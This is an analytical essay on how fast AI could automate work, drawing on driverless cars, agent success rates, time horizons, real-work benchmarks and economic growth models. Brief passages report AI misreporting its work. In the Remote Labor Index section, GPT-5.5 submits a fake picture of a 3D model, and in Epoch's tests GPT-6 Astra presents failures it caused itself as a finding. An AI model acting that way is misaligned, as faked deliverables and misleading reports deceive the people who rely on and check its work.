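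In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Google's project, now called Waymo, began testing on public roads in 2009 but did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until October 2020, and only in part of the Phoenix area.

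Much of the delay came from rare events. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of strange situation, such as a loose horse or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and a car meets each kind once every ten million miles. The car then meets a strange situation every 10,000 miles, which is less than the average American drives in a year. Teaching the car to handle one kind removes only a thousandth of the problem, and engineers may have to drive it ten million miles to find another example of that kind.

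Rare events also make safety hard to prove. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road. A self-driving fleet with no deaths would still have to drive about three times that distance, or 240 million miles, to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries were 95% less common. The reduction in injury crashes ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

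Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used public crash reports, so other researchers can check it. The comparison also depends on an estimate that police never hear about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently studied about 50 million earlier miles and found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes that drivers must report to the police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own later figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but they cover a different period and type of crash.

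The cars have a good record only in places Waymo has prepared for. They drive on city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and people in remote centres help them when the software can't handle a situation. The figures for human drivers in Waymo's comparison exclude freeways, where its cars have done less well. Fortune reported that California barred them from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. It kept operating on city streets, where it was giving more than half a million rides a week.

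Waymo's progress was uneven even after the technology worked. Its weekly rides grew 25-fold, from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. At that rate, they could have passed a million by early 2026, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, but by November 2025 they had only about doubled.

Sceptics were right for more than a decade that driverless cars were not about to replace drivers, but they would have been wrong to conclude that the cars would never work. The cars came into use slowly, one city and one type of road at a time. If household robots followed the same schedule from April 2025, when Physical Intelligence reported its first results in homes its robots had never been in, they would first work unsupervised for paying customers in about 2036 and be common in a few cities in the early 2040s.

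Robots for physical work might take less time to develop than self-driving cars. Their developers can start from models that already understand pictures and instructions, which Google's engineers didn't have in 2009, and mistakes in some tasks, such as folding towels, don't endanger anyone. But driving is a single skill, practised on roads with common rules, while a plumber or a care worker needs hundreds of skills and works in buildings that aren't standardised. Companies will probably automate laundries and warehouses, where they can arrange the room around the robot, years before anyone trusts a robot to lift a frail patient out of the bath.

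## Why do models that pass long tests still fail at ordinary work?

The best models complete software tests that take a person a week, yet they often fail at an afternoon's work for a colleague. Clumsy robots can't explain these failures when the work takes place entirely on a computer. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call such models "jagged" in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, because they match experts at many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple.

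### How often do agents finish real research tasks?

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), a report on how the company's researchers use coding agents, models that write and run programs by themselves. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without human intervention.

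| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents improved quickly but still failed or needed help more than half the time. On METR's tests, the best models complete half of the tasks that take a person about 40 hours.

OpenAI explained how it scores tasks in an earlier report, from September, that is also part of *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and task length is an estimate of how long a person would take. The figures leave out tasks whose outcome was unclear. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures and cautioned that researchers may also have changed what they delegate.

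Success depended heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes reports that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. Differences in task length may explain part of this gap.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and, like METR, found the agents' judgement weak. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that researchers would keep having better ideas than AI.

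Yet in a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful if people can check its work quickly. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, and the person redoes every failed task from scratch. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, the person spends an average of just under two hours per task. The team saves about a third of its time, but it still needs people who can do every task.

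Heavy use of agents doesn't always mean more results. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI's use of agents had grown about tenfold since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. That may be partly because experiments need computing power, which agents can't supply.

### Are the charts of AI progress wrong?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam argues that results from real work have refuted the best-known forecasts. Naam compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates made by converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon. At 80% success, the estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by factors of 111 and 114.

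The index score of the best model on 1 September converts to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon, about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, about 9 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. The table uses lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups of tasks, which are the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale. For each month, METR's S-shaped curve is drawn through the two success rates.

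| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

Two data points a month are very little data, and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range OpenAI reported. But the October result is close to Naam's 12 minutes. The estimates also suggest that the rate of progress depends on the success rate required. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon hardly changed.

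Impossible tasks could produce this pattern, which is one of the objections Naam discusses. A researcher may ask an agent to make a bad idea work, or to fix a fault in a system the agent can't access. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, even a perfect agent could succeed at no more than 80% of them. Counting only the possible tasks would raise OpenAI's October horizons to about 45 minutes at 80% success and about four hours at 50%. The correction is large at 80%, but it still leaves a tenfold gap between OpenAI's 50% horizon and METR's.

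Another objection is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure. Estimated horizons grow exponentially with the index score, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in hours. The 26.7-hour estimate also looks too long beside METR's results, since a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours must have a much shorter 80% horizon. Naam's largest ratios are therefore better evidence against the conversion from scores to hours than against METR's measurements. He also considers whether Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain part of the 133-fold gap, but not the 33-fold gap, which compares estimates for the same models.

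People may also delegate harder tasks as models improve. A researcher who has watched agents handle routine three-hour jobs may start to give them vaguer ones of the same length, which would hide some of the progress. But as The Rundown AI notes, researchers may also have got better at choosing what to delegate, which would exaggerate the progress. The figures also leave out tasks that nobody thought worth giving to an agent.

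Much of the gap may arise because METR timed skilled people who were usually new to the material. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites a check in which METR's engineers fixed problems in their own code 5 to 18 times as fast as these outsiders. Dividing 40 hours by 5 to 18 gives 2.2 to 8 hours, a range that just includes OpenAI's 2.2. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, familiarity alone could explain most of the gap at 50% success. But the speed advantage is probably smaller for very long tasks, because an outsider who works on something for a week learns a lot about it.

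The tests are also tidier than most work, since a single mistake rarely ruins a task and little changes except through the model's own actions. METR rated its tasks on 16 kinds of messiness in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and Witkin notes that no model tested then succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are now well out of date, but the difference between tests and work remains. METR (2026) reports that time horizons for operating software by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for programming, partly because the models had poor vision. It also cites an OpenAI test on paid software jobs, where a job's price had no correlation with how often models succeeded. If higher-priced jobs generally take longer, something other than length made those jobs hard.

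### How much does reliability shorten the horizon?

Epoch AI points out that a model's time horizon depends strongly on how often it has to succeed. Toby Ord suggested a simple rule for this in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, just as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in every minute. If its 50% horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is then

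0.5^(t/h)

The table applies this to a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The last column instead uses METR's curve, flattened to match the slope of the curve through OpenAI's October figures.

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, shallow curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 90% | 6.1 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 95% | 3 hours | 28 minutes |
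| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

Ord's rule doesn't fit OpenAI's data well. Agents completed 46% of tasks of one length, so the rule predicts that they would complete 0.46², or 21%, of tasks twice as long. They completed 35%. In March, the rule would have predicted 5%, but agents completed 13%.

The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Under Ord's rule, an agent would complete every task at its 50% horizon about half the time, but by METR's rule of thumb it always completes a third of them and never completes another third. Some long tasks are easy for AI, so its success rate falls more slowly with task length than Ord's rule predicts. Some short tasks are hard, so the horizon for 99% success may be even shorter than his rule predicts.

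Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. The missing data matter because two reasonable curves in the table that agree at 50% differ by a factor of about 15 at 99%. An employer who wants AI to run payroll unsupervised needs to know which curve is closer to the truth.

People don't succeed at 99% of week-long projects either, but a good employee often notices trouble and asks for help. If an agent failed at 20% of its tasks but reported three-quarters of those failures, only 5% of its tasks would end in an unreported failure. For many jobs, recognizing when to stop and ask for help could be as useful as a higher success rate.

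If horizons kept growing at every success rate, low reliability would also cause only a delay. Under Ord's rule, raising the 99% horizon from 35 minutes to 40 hours would take about six doublings, or 22 months at the pace of METR's tests. Under the shallow curve, reaching 40 hours would take ten doublings, or three years. OpenAI's data give reason to doubt that reliability will improve this quickly, because the 80% horizon seems to have grown little between March and October.

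### Can models learn on the job?

Some sceptics think that models lack the ability to learn from practice, and that no amount of extra reliability will replace it. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. He imagined teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play from the notes, however good they became.

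Today's models have roughly this problem because developers normally fix a model's parameters when training ends. The model can use whatever is in its context, the text it is currently processing, but it keeps nothing after the session unless another program saves it. The speed of METR's engineers on their own code suggests how much employees gain from experience, which a model may have to work without.

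In *Project Vend*, a 2025 test by Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, setting prices, ordering stock and answering customers. It gave discounts to Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers. When an employee questioned this, the model said it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. A human shopkeeper who understood the objection would probably have stopped for good.

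The shop did much better in a second phase later that year, with newer models, better record-keeping tools and fixed procedures. This suggests that notes and checklists can replace some of what an employee remembers. But the researchers changed the model at the same time, so it isn't clear how much the tools helped.

Evidence from OpenAI also favours this view. Teams there used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments broke. OpenAI says that attendance fell in 2026 and that one team stopped holding them, as colleagues found that agents excelled at solving problems with the company's internal systems. A new employee might need months to learn those systems, but an agent can apparently learn enough by reading the code and error messages each time.

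A longer context would help where the knowledge is already in writing. An employee who reads and hears 20,000 words a day for 230 working days a year takes in 4.6 million words, or about six million tokens. A model with a context of one million tokens could hold two months of this, and some program would have to summarise the rest. But nobody knows in advance which details will matter. A summary of a dull meeting might omit that one client refused to discuss prices by email, which becomes important only when the contract comes up for renewal.

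Developers could instead retrain the model on its experience, perhaps every night. Retraining already works for skills, but the model in the simulated customer-support department needed 1,000 scored tasks for a modest improvement. A day of work produces far fewer examples, and most have no score. Training on new material can also damage what a model already knows, so the employer would have to keep testing its old abilities.

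Readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often covers AI, disagree about whether models need a new training method to learn continually. One suspects that practicality and cost now limit continual learning more than any real technical barrier does, and that companies would pursue it harder if their present approach stopped producing gains. Another replies that reinforcement learning can't turn a model that learned by imitation into one that learns continually, and that developers would have to train a model to learn continually from the start.

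The evidence so far favors the first view, since agents became useful to programmers before anyone had solved continual learning. But a model can reread a program each time it starts work, while much of what a manager knows isn't written down. The lack of continual learning is therefore a less serious obstacle to automating programming than to automating a manager's job, unless models can learn from far fewer examples than they do now.

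### Do models need too many examples?

Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves from each example. A child has heard roughly 100 million words by the age of about 13. Llama 3 was trained on about 11 trillion words, 110,000 times as many. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while developers have worked on driverless cars for years and used enormous amounts of data.

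These comparisons count everything a model learns from scratch, but a developer only has to do that training once. For jobs, the number of examples a trained model needs to learn a new skill matters more. OpenAI's mathematics model used a trick that only a handful of people had tried before, and a few hundred rated arguments made a small model much better at judging philosophy. Yet the customer-support model still failed at almost two-thirds of its tasks after practising on 1,000 others. Models seem to need few examples when they can build on what they already know, but many more to change how they behave over a long task.

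If many workers do the same job, a company can make up for poor sample efficiency by spending more on training. At the prices Barber and Denain found, 1,000 practice tasks and the computing to train on them would cost at most about $4.4 million, or $44 per worker in an occupation with 100,000 workers. Teaching a model the habits of a single firm with 20 employees would cost up to about $220,000 per worker, and the firm might not have 1,000 examples to offer. Poor sample efficiency is therefore a much bigger obstacle to automating work that depends on knowledge of one workplace than to automating work that is similar across an occupation.

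Developers can also pool what many copies of a model learn. If 10,000 copies each handle ten unusual insurance claims, the developer can train the next version on all 100,000, more than any claims adjuster sees in a career. Insurers would have to share their records, and somebody would have to determine which claims the copies handled well. Pooling would help little with facts that are true in only one office.

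### What happens when the situation is new?

LeCun's other argument is that errors accumulate. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that all n tokens stay on course is (1 − e)^n, which is Ord's rule in another form. LeCun concludes that language models are a dead end and that AI needs a world model, an internal simulation it can use to predict the results of its actions.

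But models can go back and fix mistakes, and the error rate e has fallen. Under Ord's rule, GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025 meant a 26% chance of a fatal mistake in each hour of work. A horizon of 40 hours means a 1.7% chance. Accumulating errors will limit models only if developers can no longer make errors rarer, and the formula gives no reason to expect that.

Sutskever's criticism is harder to answer. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to new problems. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career, and thinks that models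 resemble the first. He suspects that developers make the problem worse by choosing training tasks with public tests in mind, which would explain why models score well on tests but disappoint at work.

Some users notice a difference between test scores and usefulness. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was highly intelligent but had become less useful in many ways, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. This is one person's impression, but a company that chose software by test scores alone could make an expensive mistake.

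ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2025, directly tests the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle follows its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, while the best models scored below 5%. By December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had passed 50%. So models can work out new rules, and they got better at it very quickly. But each puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, and developers can practise on thousands of similar ones. At work, the first difficulty is often noticing that the usual rule no longer applies.

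Marcus suggests testing whether a model can watch a two-hour film that nobody has seen before and sensibly discuss the main points of its plot. He also credits much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check a model's code, rather than to larger models. It makes no difference to an employer whether an ability comes from the neural network or the tools around it, but it matters for forecasting because such tools help most where a program can check the work.

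The strongest evidence against Sutskever's view is that success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Researchers chose those tasks because they wanted the work done, so training aimed only at public tests should not have helped much. Some of the gain may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, and most of the work was probably close to programming, which models are trained on more than almost anything else. Similar records from a hospital's billing office or a city's housing department would be a better test of how well models do work that nobody trained them to do.

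## How far is it from doing some tasks to doing nearly all of them?

Most of the evidence about AI at work comes from programming and research, but most people do other kinds of work. In the broadest test of those other kinds, the research group MIT FutureTech asked experienced workers to judge AI's attempts at tasks from their own occupations.

### How much text-based work can AI do?

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) started with 18,786 tasks from O\*NET, the US catalogue of occupations. It kept the 11,768 for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, and had results for 6,648 of them by July 2026. GPT-5 turned each task into realistic assignments of about 150 words that included all the necessary information. Five of the study's 41 models then answered each assignment in up to 700 words. People with at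 least six months' experience in the occupation judged the answers without being told that AI had written them.

Across 60,845 ratings, the judges thought a manager would accept 60% of the answers without edits. They considered 49.7% of the answers at least as good as an average worker's, including 27% that they considered better.

In the second quarter of 2024, the best models succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded at more than 70%. Failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continued, the best models would succeed at 88% to 97% of the tasks studied by 2030, depending on task length. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow. But their newest models date from August 2025, before the acceleration METR measured in 2026, so the projection could also be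 too low.

The study's title contrasts two kinds of progress. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from almost always failing at tasks of a certain length to almost always succeeding. In a rising tide, it gets somewhat better at tasks of every length at once. Which pattern occurs depends on how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In the MIT data, making a task ten times as long lowers the success rate only from 60% to 53%. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues found in METR's data on software and research tasks, it would fall to 34%. They conclude that progress on most work resembles a rising tide. Errors in the workers' estimates of task length would make the decline look less steep than it is, but a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference between the two datasets.

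A flat curve also makes time horizons misleading. In the MIT data, doubling a task's length lowers the odds of success by only 8%, so a slight improvement lets a model succeed as often on tasks twice as long. Task length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's tests, yet success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. In a preliminary version of their paper from March, based on 17,000 ratings, Mertens and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.8 months. The larger sample changed that figure a lot but hardly changed how fast the failure rate fell, the measure they prefer.

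Success rates varied surprisingly little between fields, from 49.8% in law to 69% in installation and repair, where the study covered only the parts of the job that AI can do in writing. Management scored 56%, about the same as computing and mathematics, although developers rarely test models on management. This is evidence that AI does not do much worse at written work in fields that developers have neglected.

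But the assignments left out much of what makes management difficult. The models never had to find the relevant facts, open a file or talk to anyone. The judges also rated the written answers without seeing the results of using them, so a plan to reorganise a department could earn a high rating even if it would drive away the best staff.

### Why do tests of real work give such different scores?

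GDPval, a test from OpenAI, compares models' work with that of experts in 44 US occupations. In October 2025, the best model matched or beat the experts 47.6% of the time. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts by February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 was probably better. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI gave no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra.

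The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 real projects from the freelance website Upwork, in 23 fields that include architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). In October 2025, when the best GDPval score was 47.6%, the best agent completed 2.5% of these projects.

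The two tests differ in how much of the work the AI has to do. Epoch AI argues that GDPval, like other benchmarks, favours clean tasks with a clear end point. A freelance project starts with a client's brief and may require a consistent set of 3D models, drawings and videos. Suppose a project has five parts and an AI does each one acceptably 84% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, all five parts will be acceptable only 42% of the time. Many of the projects also require the AI to see well and use specialised software, which have been much harder for AI than writing.

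Scores on the index have since risen fast. Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1% in July 2026, according to 新智元, and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November, according to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. The best score has doubled about every three months, but it can double only once more before it nears 100%.

Part of the gain came from better tools around the models. In the July tests, a second agent played a demanding client, opened the files and sent faulty work back. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, while the other models had $50. If Fable 5 had used its full budget every time, each accepted project would have cost about $930, counting the money spent on rejected ones, while the average project was worth $600. So an agent may be able to do some of the work before it is cheap enough to replace the freelancer.

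The Center also tried using AI to judge the projects. The AI judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the 3D model could have noticed.

Models score even lower on harder tasks. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested them in 11 valuable fields, including chip design, finance and law, and the best scored 12%. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). Kan and colleagues think it's a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does, because AI will earn most of its early revenue in a few of them. That is a good reason for an investor to prefer GDPx, but its choice of fields, which deliberately leaves out government,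 real estate and insurance, makes it a poor guide to most jobs.

| Test | What the AI produces | What the score measures | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT FutureTech | Answer of up to 700 words | Answers a manager would accept unedited | Over 70% on 1.5-hour tasks (2025) |
| GDPval | Work from one of 44 occupations | Quality compared with an expert's work | At least level with experts (early 2026) |
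| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance project | Projects a client would accept | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| GDPx | Difficult work in 11 valuable fields | Success on 206 tasks | 12% (early November 2026) |

These percentages depend so much on how the testers chose the tasks and how much help they gave the model that none of them measures the share of the economy's work that AI can do.

### Why might AI do the tasks but not the job?

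For the February article, Epoch AI's Anson Ho tried to automate parts of his own job. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks and estimated when AI would have a 50% chance of doing each one well enough for him to use the result.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a website that simulates an economic model | Working site with wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
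| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | So many small errors that he would rather start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, footnotes invented | Mid-2028 |

Ho finds the third task tedious rather than difficult, and it takes him about two hours. How hard his tasks are for a person would have been a poor guide to which ones AI would do first.

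He doesn't expect to lose his job as soon as AI can do all three. When AI takes over one task, people spend more time on the others, and some of those may be tasks nobody thought to list. For example, Epoch AI's staff prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions. If AI wrote better questions, they would still have to understand the answers and ask good follow-up questions. Ho thinks people who predict automation by reducing a job to one or two tasks will usually expect it too soon.

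Epoch AI repeated the exercise that autumn with a larger set of its regular work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the standards required of an employee's work, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Hong (2026) tested newer models that November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and still none met the employee standard.

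A model that scores 65% may have covered less than 65% of the distance to automation, because the remaining standards may be the hardest. Automation could also increase suddenly after a long period of steady improvement. If a model rises from 65% to 95% on every task, a person may still have to fix each result until it reaches 100%. Epoch AI has already removed one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. The small effect of AI on employment so far is therefore weak evidence that its abilities have stopped improving.

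Even under the MIT projection for 2030, AI would fail often. If a worker does ten tasks a day and AI has a 92% chance of succeeding at each, it would complete all ten successfully on only 43% of days. Someone has to find the failures, and when work is hard to check, finding them may take nearly as long as doing the work.

### How much more computing would the remaining tasks take?

The tests don't show how much better AI would have to become to do everything. Tom Davidson tried to estimate this in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that also helped pay for the MIT study. He asked how many times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) developers would need to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks as to train AI that can do only 20% of them. He calls this ratio the effective FLOP gap, after the floating-point operation, a single step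 of arithmetic.

Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020 and includes the thinking involved in physical jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. A task counts only if AI can do it "readily", meaning that organisations could profitably adapt their work to it within a year if they made this a priority. He starts at 20% because AI might reach 5% through a single success, such as driverless cars, and might already be transforming the economy at 50%.

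His best guess is a 10,000-fold gap, but he considers anything from about tenfold to 100 million-fold plausible. Two arguments favour a small gap:

- **Brain size.** Among people, a brain that is 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points. If that pattern held much further, a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points, which Davidson thinks would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as large might need 100 times the training compute. If training instead resembles a lifetime of human learning, ten times might be enough.
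- **The trouble of automating part of a job.** An employer may have to reorganise a whole office to use AI for a fifth of the work. If so, AI may not readily do 20% of tasks until it is almost good enough to do them all.

Other evidence favours a large gap:

- **Past models.** GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing to train as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two improvements of that size, or about 90,000 times as much.
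- **Differences between tests.** He expected models to solve some language tests with about 10,000 times less computing than others, and jobs vary more than language tests do.
- **Long tasks.** AI might learn the first fifth of tasks from examples that take ten seconds each but need month-long examples for the rest. That would multiply the computing by more than 100,000.

He also calculates an upper limit of about a billion-fold, assuming that training AI for all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 operations with 2020 methods and that training it for 20% of them would take more than 10^27.

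In software, the difficulty of long tasks is a weaker reason than it was to think AI is far from doing nearly all the work. The best models already complete half of METR's 40-hour tasks, and a working month is only about four times as long.

The comparisons of brains and of GPT models are limited because they mostly show how ability grows within one domain. The difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 shows how much computing it took to get better at predicting and writing text, but the gap is supposed to measure differences like how much more computing a model needs to run a hospital ward than to answer a customer's email.

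At the MIT study's rate of improvement, a model would take about 2.3 years to go from the 49.8% success rate in law to the 69% in repair. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that would be a 200-fold difference in effective compute, much less than Davidson's best guess. But this rough comparison covers only written assignments and averages over whole fields, so the gap between the easiest and hardest tasks in the economy must be larger.

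### How long would it take to cross the gap?

If the gap is a factor of G in effective compute, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, crossing the gap takes log G / log g years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that g is about ten now, and it could fall to about three if spending stopped growing and research slowed.

| Gap | Tenfold growth a year | Threefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
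| 10-fold | 1 year | 2.1 years |
| 10,000-fold | 4 years | 8.4 years |
| 100 million-fold | 8 years | 16.8 years |
| 1 billion-fold | 9 years | 18.9 years |

Uncertainty about the size of the gap matters more here than uncertainty about growth. With growth of about 3.2-fold a year, Davidson's simple calculation gives eight years to close a 10,000-fold gap. His full simulation, in which AI also speeds up its own development, gives a median of about three years.

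It is also unclear when to start counting. Davidson estimates that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, because labour earns roughly half of the world's $100 trillion output. The leading AI companies earn far less, but their revenue is a poor measure of what AI could do because employers adopt it slowly and pay less than it is worth to them. AI may already have passed the 20% mark because of the written work it can do, or it may still fall short because people have to correct so many of its results.

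The calculation fails if present methods can't learn some task at all. Davidson assumes that some amount of computing would have been enough to train AI for every cognitive task using 2020 algorithms, and that better algorithms only reduce that amount. His model also leaves out training data and environments for practice. If learning a job from a few weeks of experience requires a method that nobody has invented, or if a kind of negotiation leaves no usable records, no amount of computing would be enough and the gap would be infinite. A new method or source of data could then suddenly make the gap finite.

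If AI could never do one particular task, the increase in computing needed to do every task would be infinite, even if that task made up only 1% of the economy's work. Asking how much computing AI would need to do 50%, 80% or 95% of tasks is more useful. Suppose going from 20% to 95% of cognitive tasks took 1,000 times as much computing, and AI could never do the last 5%. If computing grew tenfold a year, AI would be able to do 95% of those tasks after three years, and people would still be doing the last 5% decades later.

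## Would such limits delay transformative AI?

If AI did 95% of cognitive tasks, the economy might grow faster than any in history, or it might keep growing at about its usual rate. The outcome depends on how much the automated work relies on the work people still do, and on whether AI can learn the remaining tasks.

### The hardest tasks could hold back all the others

Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang argued that such limits would delay transformative AI in *Why Transformative Artificial Intelligence Is Really, Really Hard to Achieve*, a 2023 essay in the online magazine The Gradient. They thought AI's hardest problems would limit its effect on growth, because an economy needs many kinds of work at once. If AI designed a thousand houses a day for a town with enough builders for ten, the town would still get only ten a day.

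The economist William Baumol described the mechanism behind this argument in the 1960s. A Beethoven string quartet takes four musicians as long to play as it did when he wrote it, while a factory worker now produces many times as much as one did then. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in step with factory pay, or few people would become musicians, so concerts get more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. It also slows growth, because people spend a growing share of their money on the services whose productivity improves least.

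Farming has already gone through the other half of this process. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Farms produce far more food per worker, but people don't want to eat twenty times as much, so farming has shrunk to about 1% of the economy. Even a vastly better tractor would barely raise national output today. AI could do the same to office work, making it abundant, cheap and a small part of the economy.

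Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back output. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), he showed with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones that growth can stay steady even if machines take over more tasks every year, because the remaining tasks limit total output. In the same framework, growth can explode once machines do every task.

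### How much would output rise?

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function puts numbers on this argument. For an economy with n equally important tasks, it is

Y = ((x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ) / n)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, each x is the amount of one task, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is low when they can't easily replace one another. Every x starts at 1, so Y does too. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so x^ρ shrinks towards zero as x grows. When AI supplies unlimited amounts of 90% of the tasks, their terms in the sum fall to zero and output becomes 0.1^(1/ρ). At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so output rises tenfold.

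Similarly, a traveller who could cross nine of a journey's ten equal stretches instantly would still need a tenth of the original time for the last one, so their average speed would rise only tenfold.

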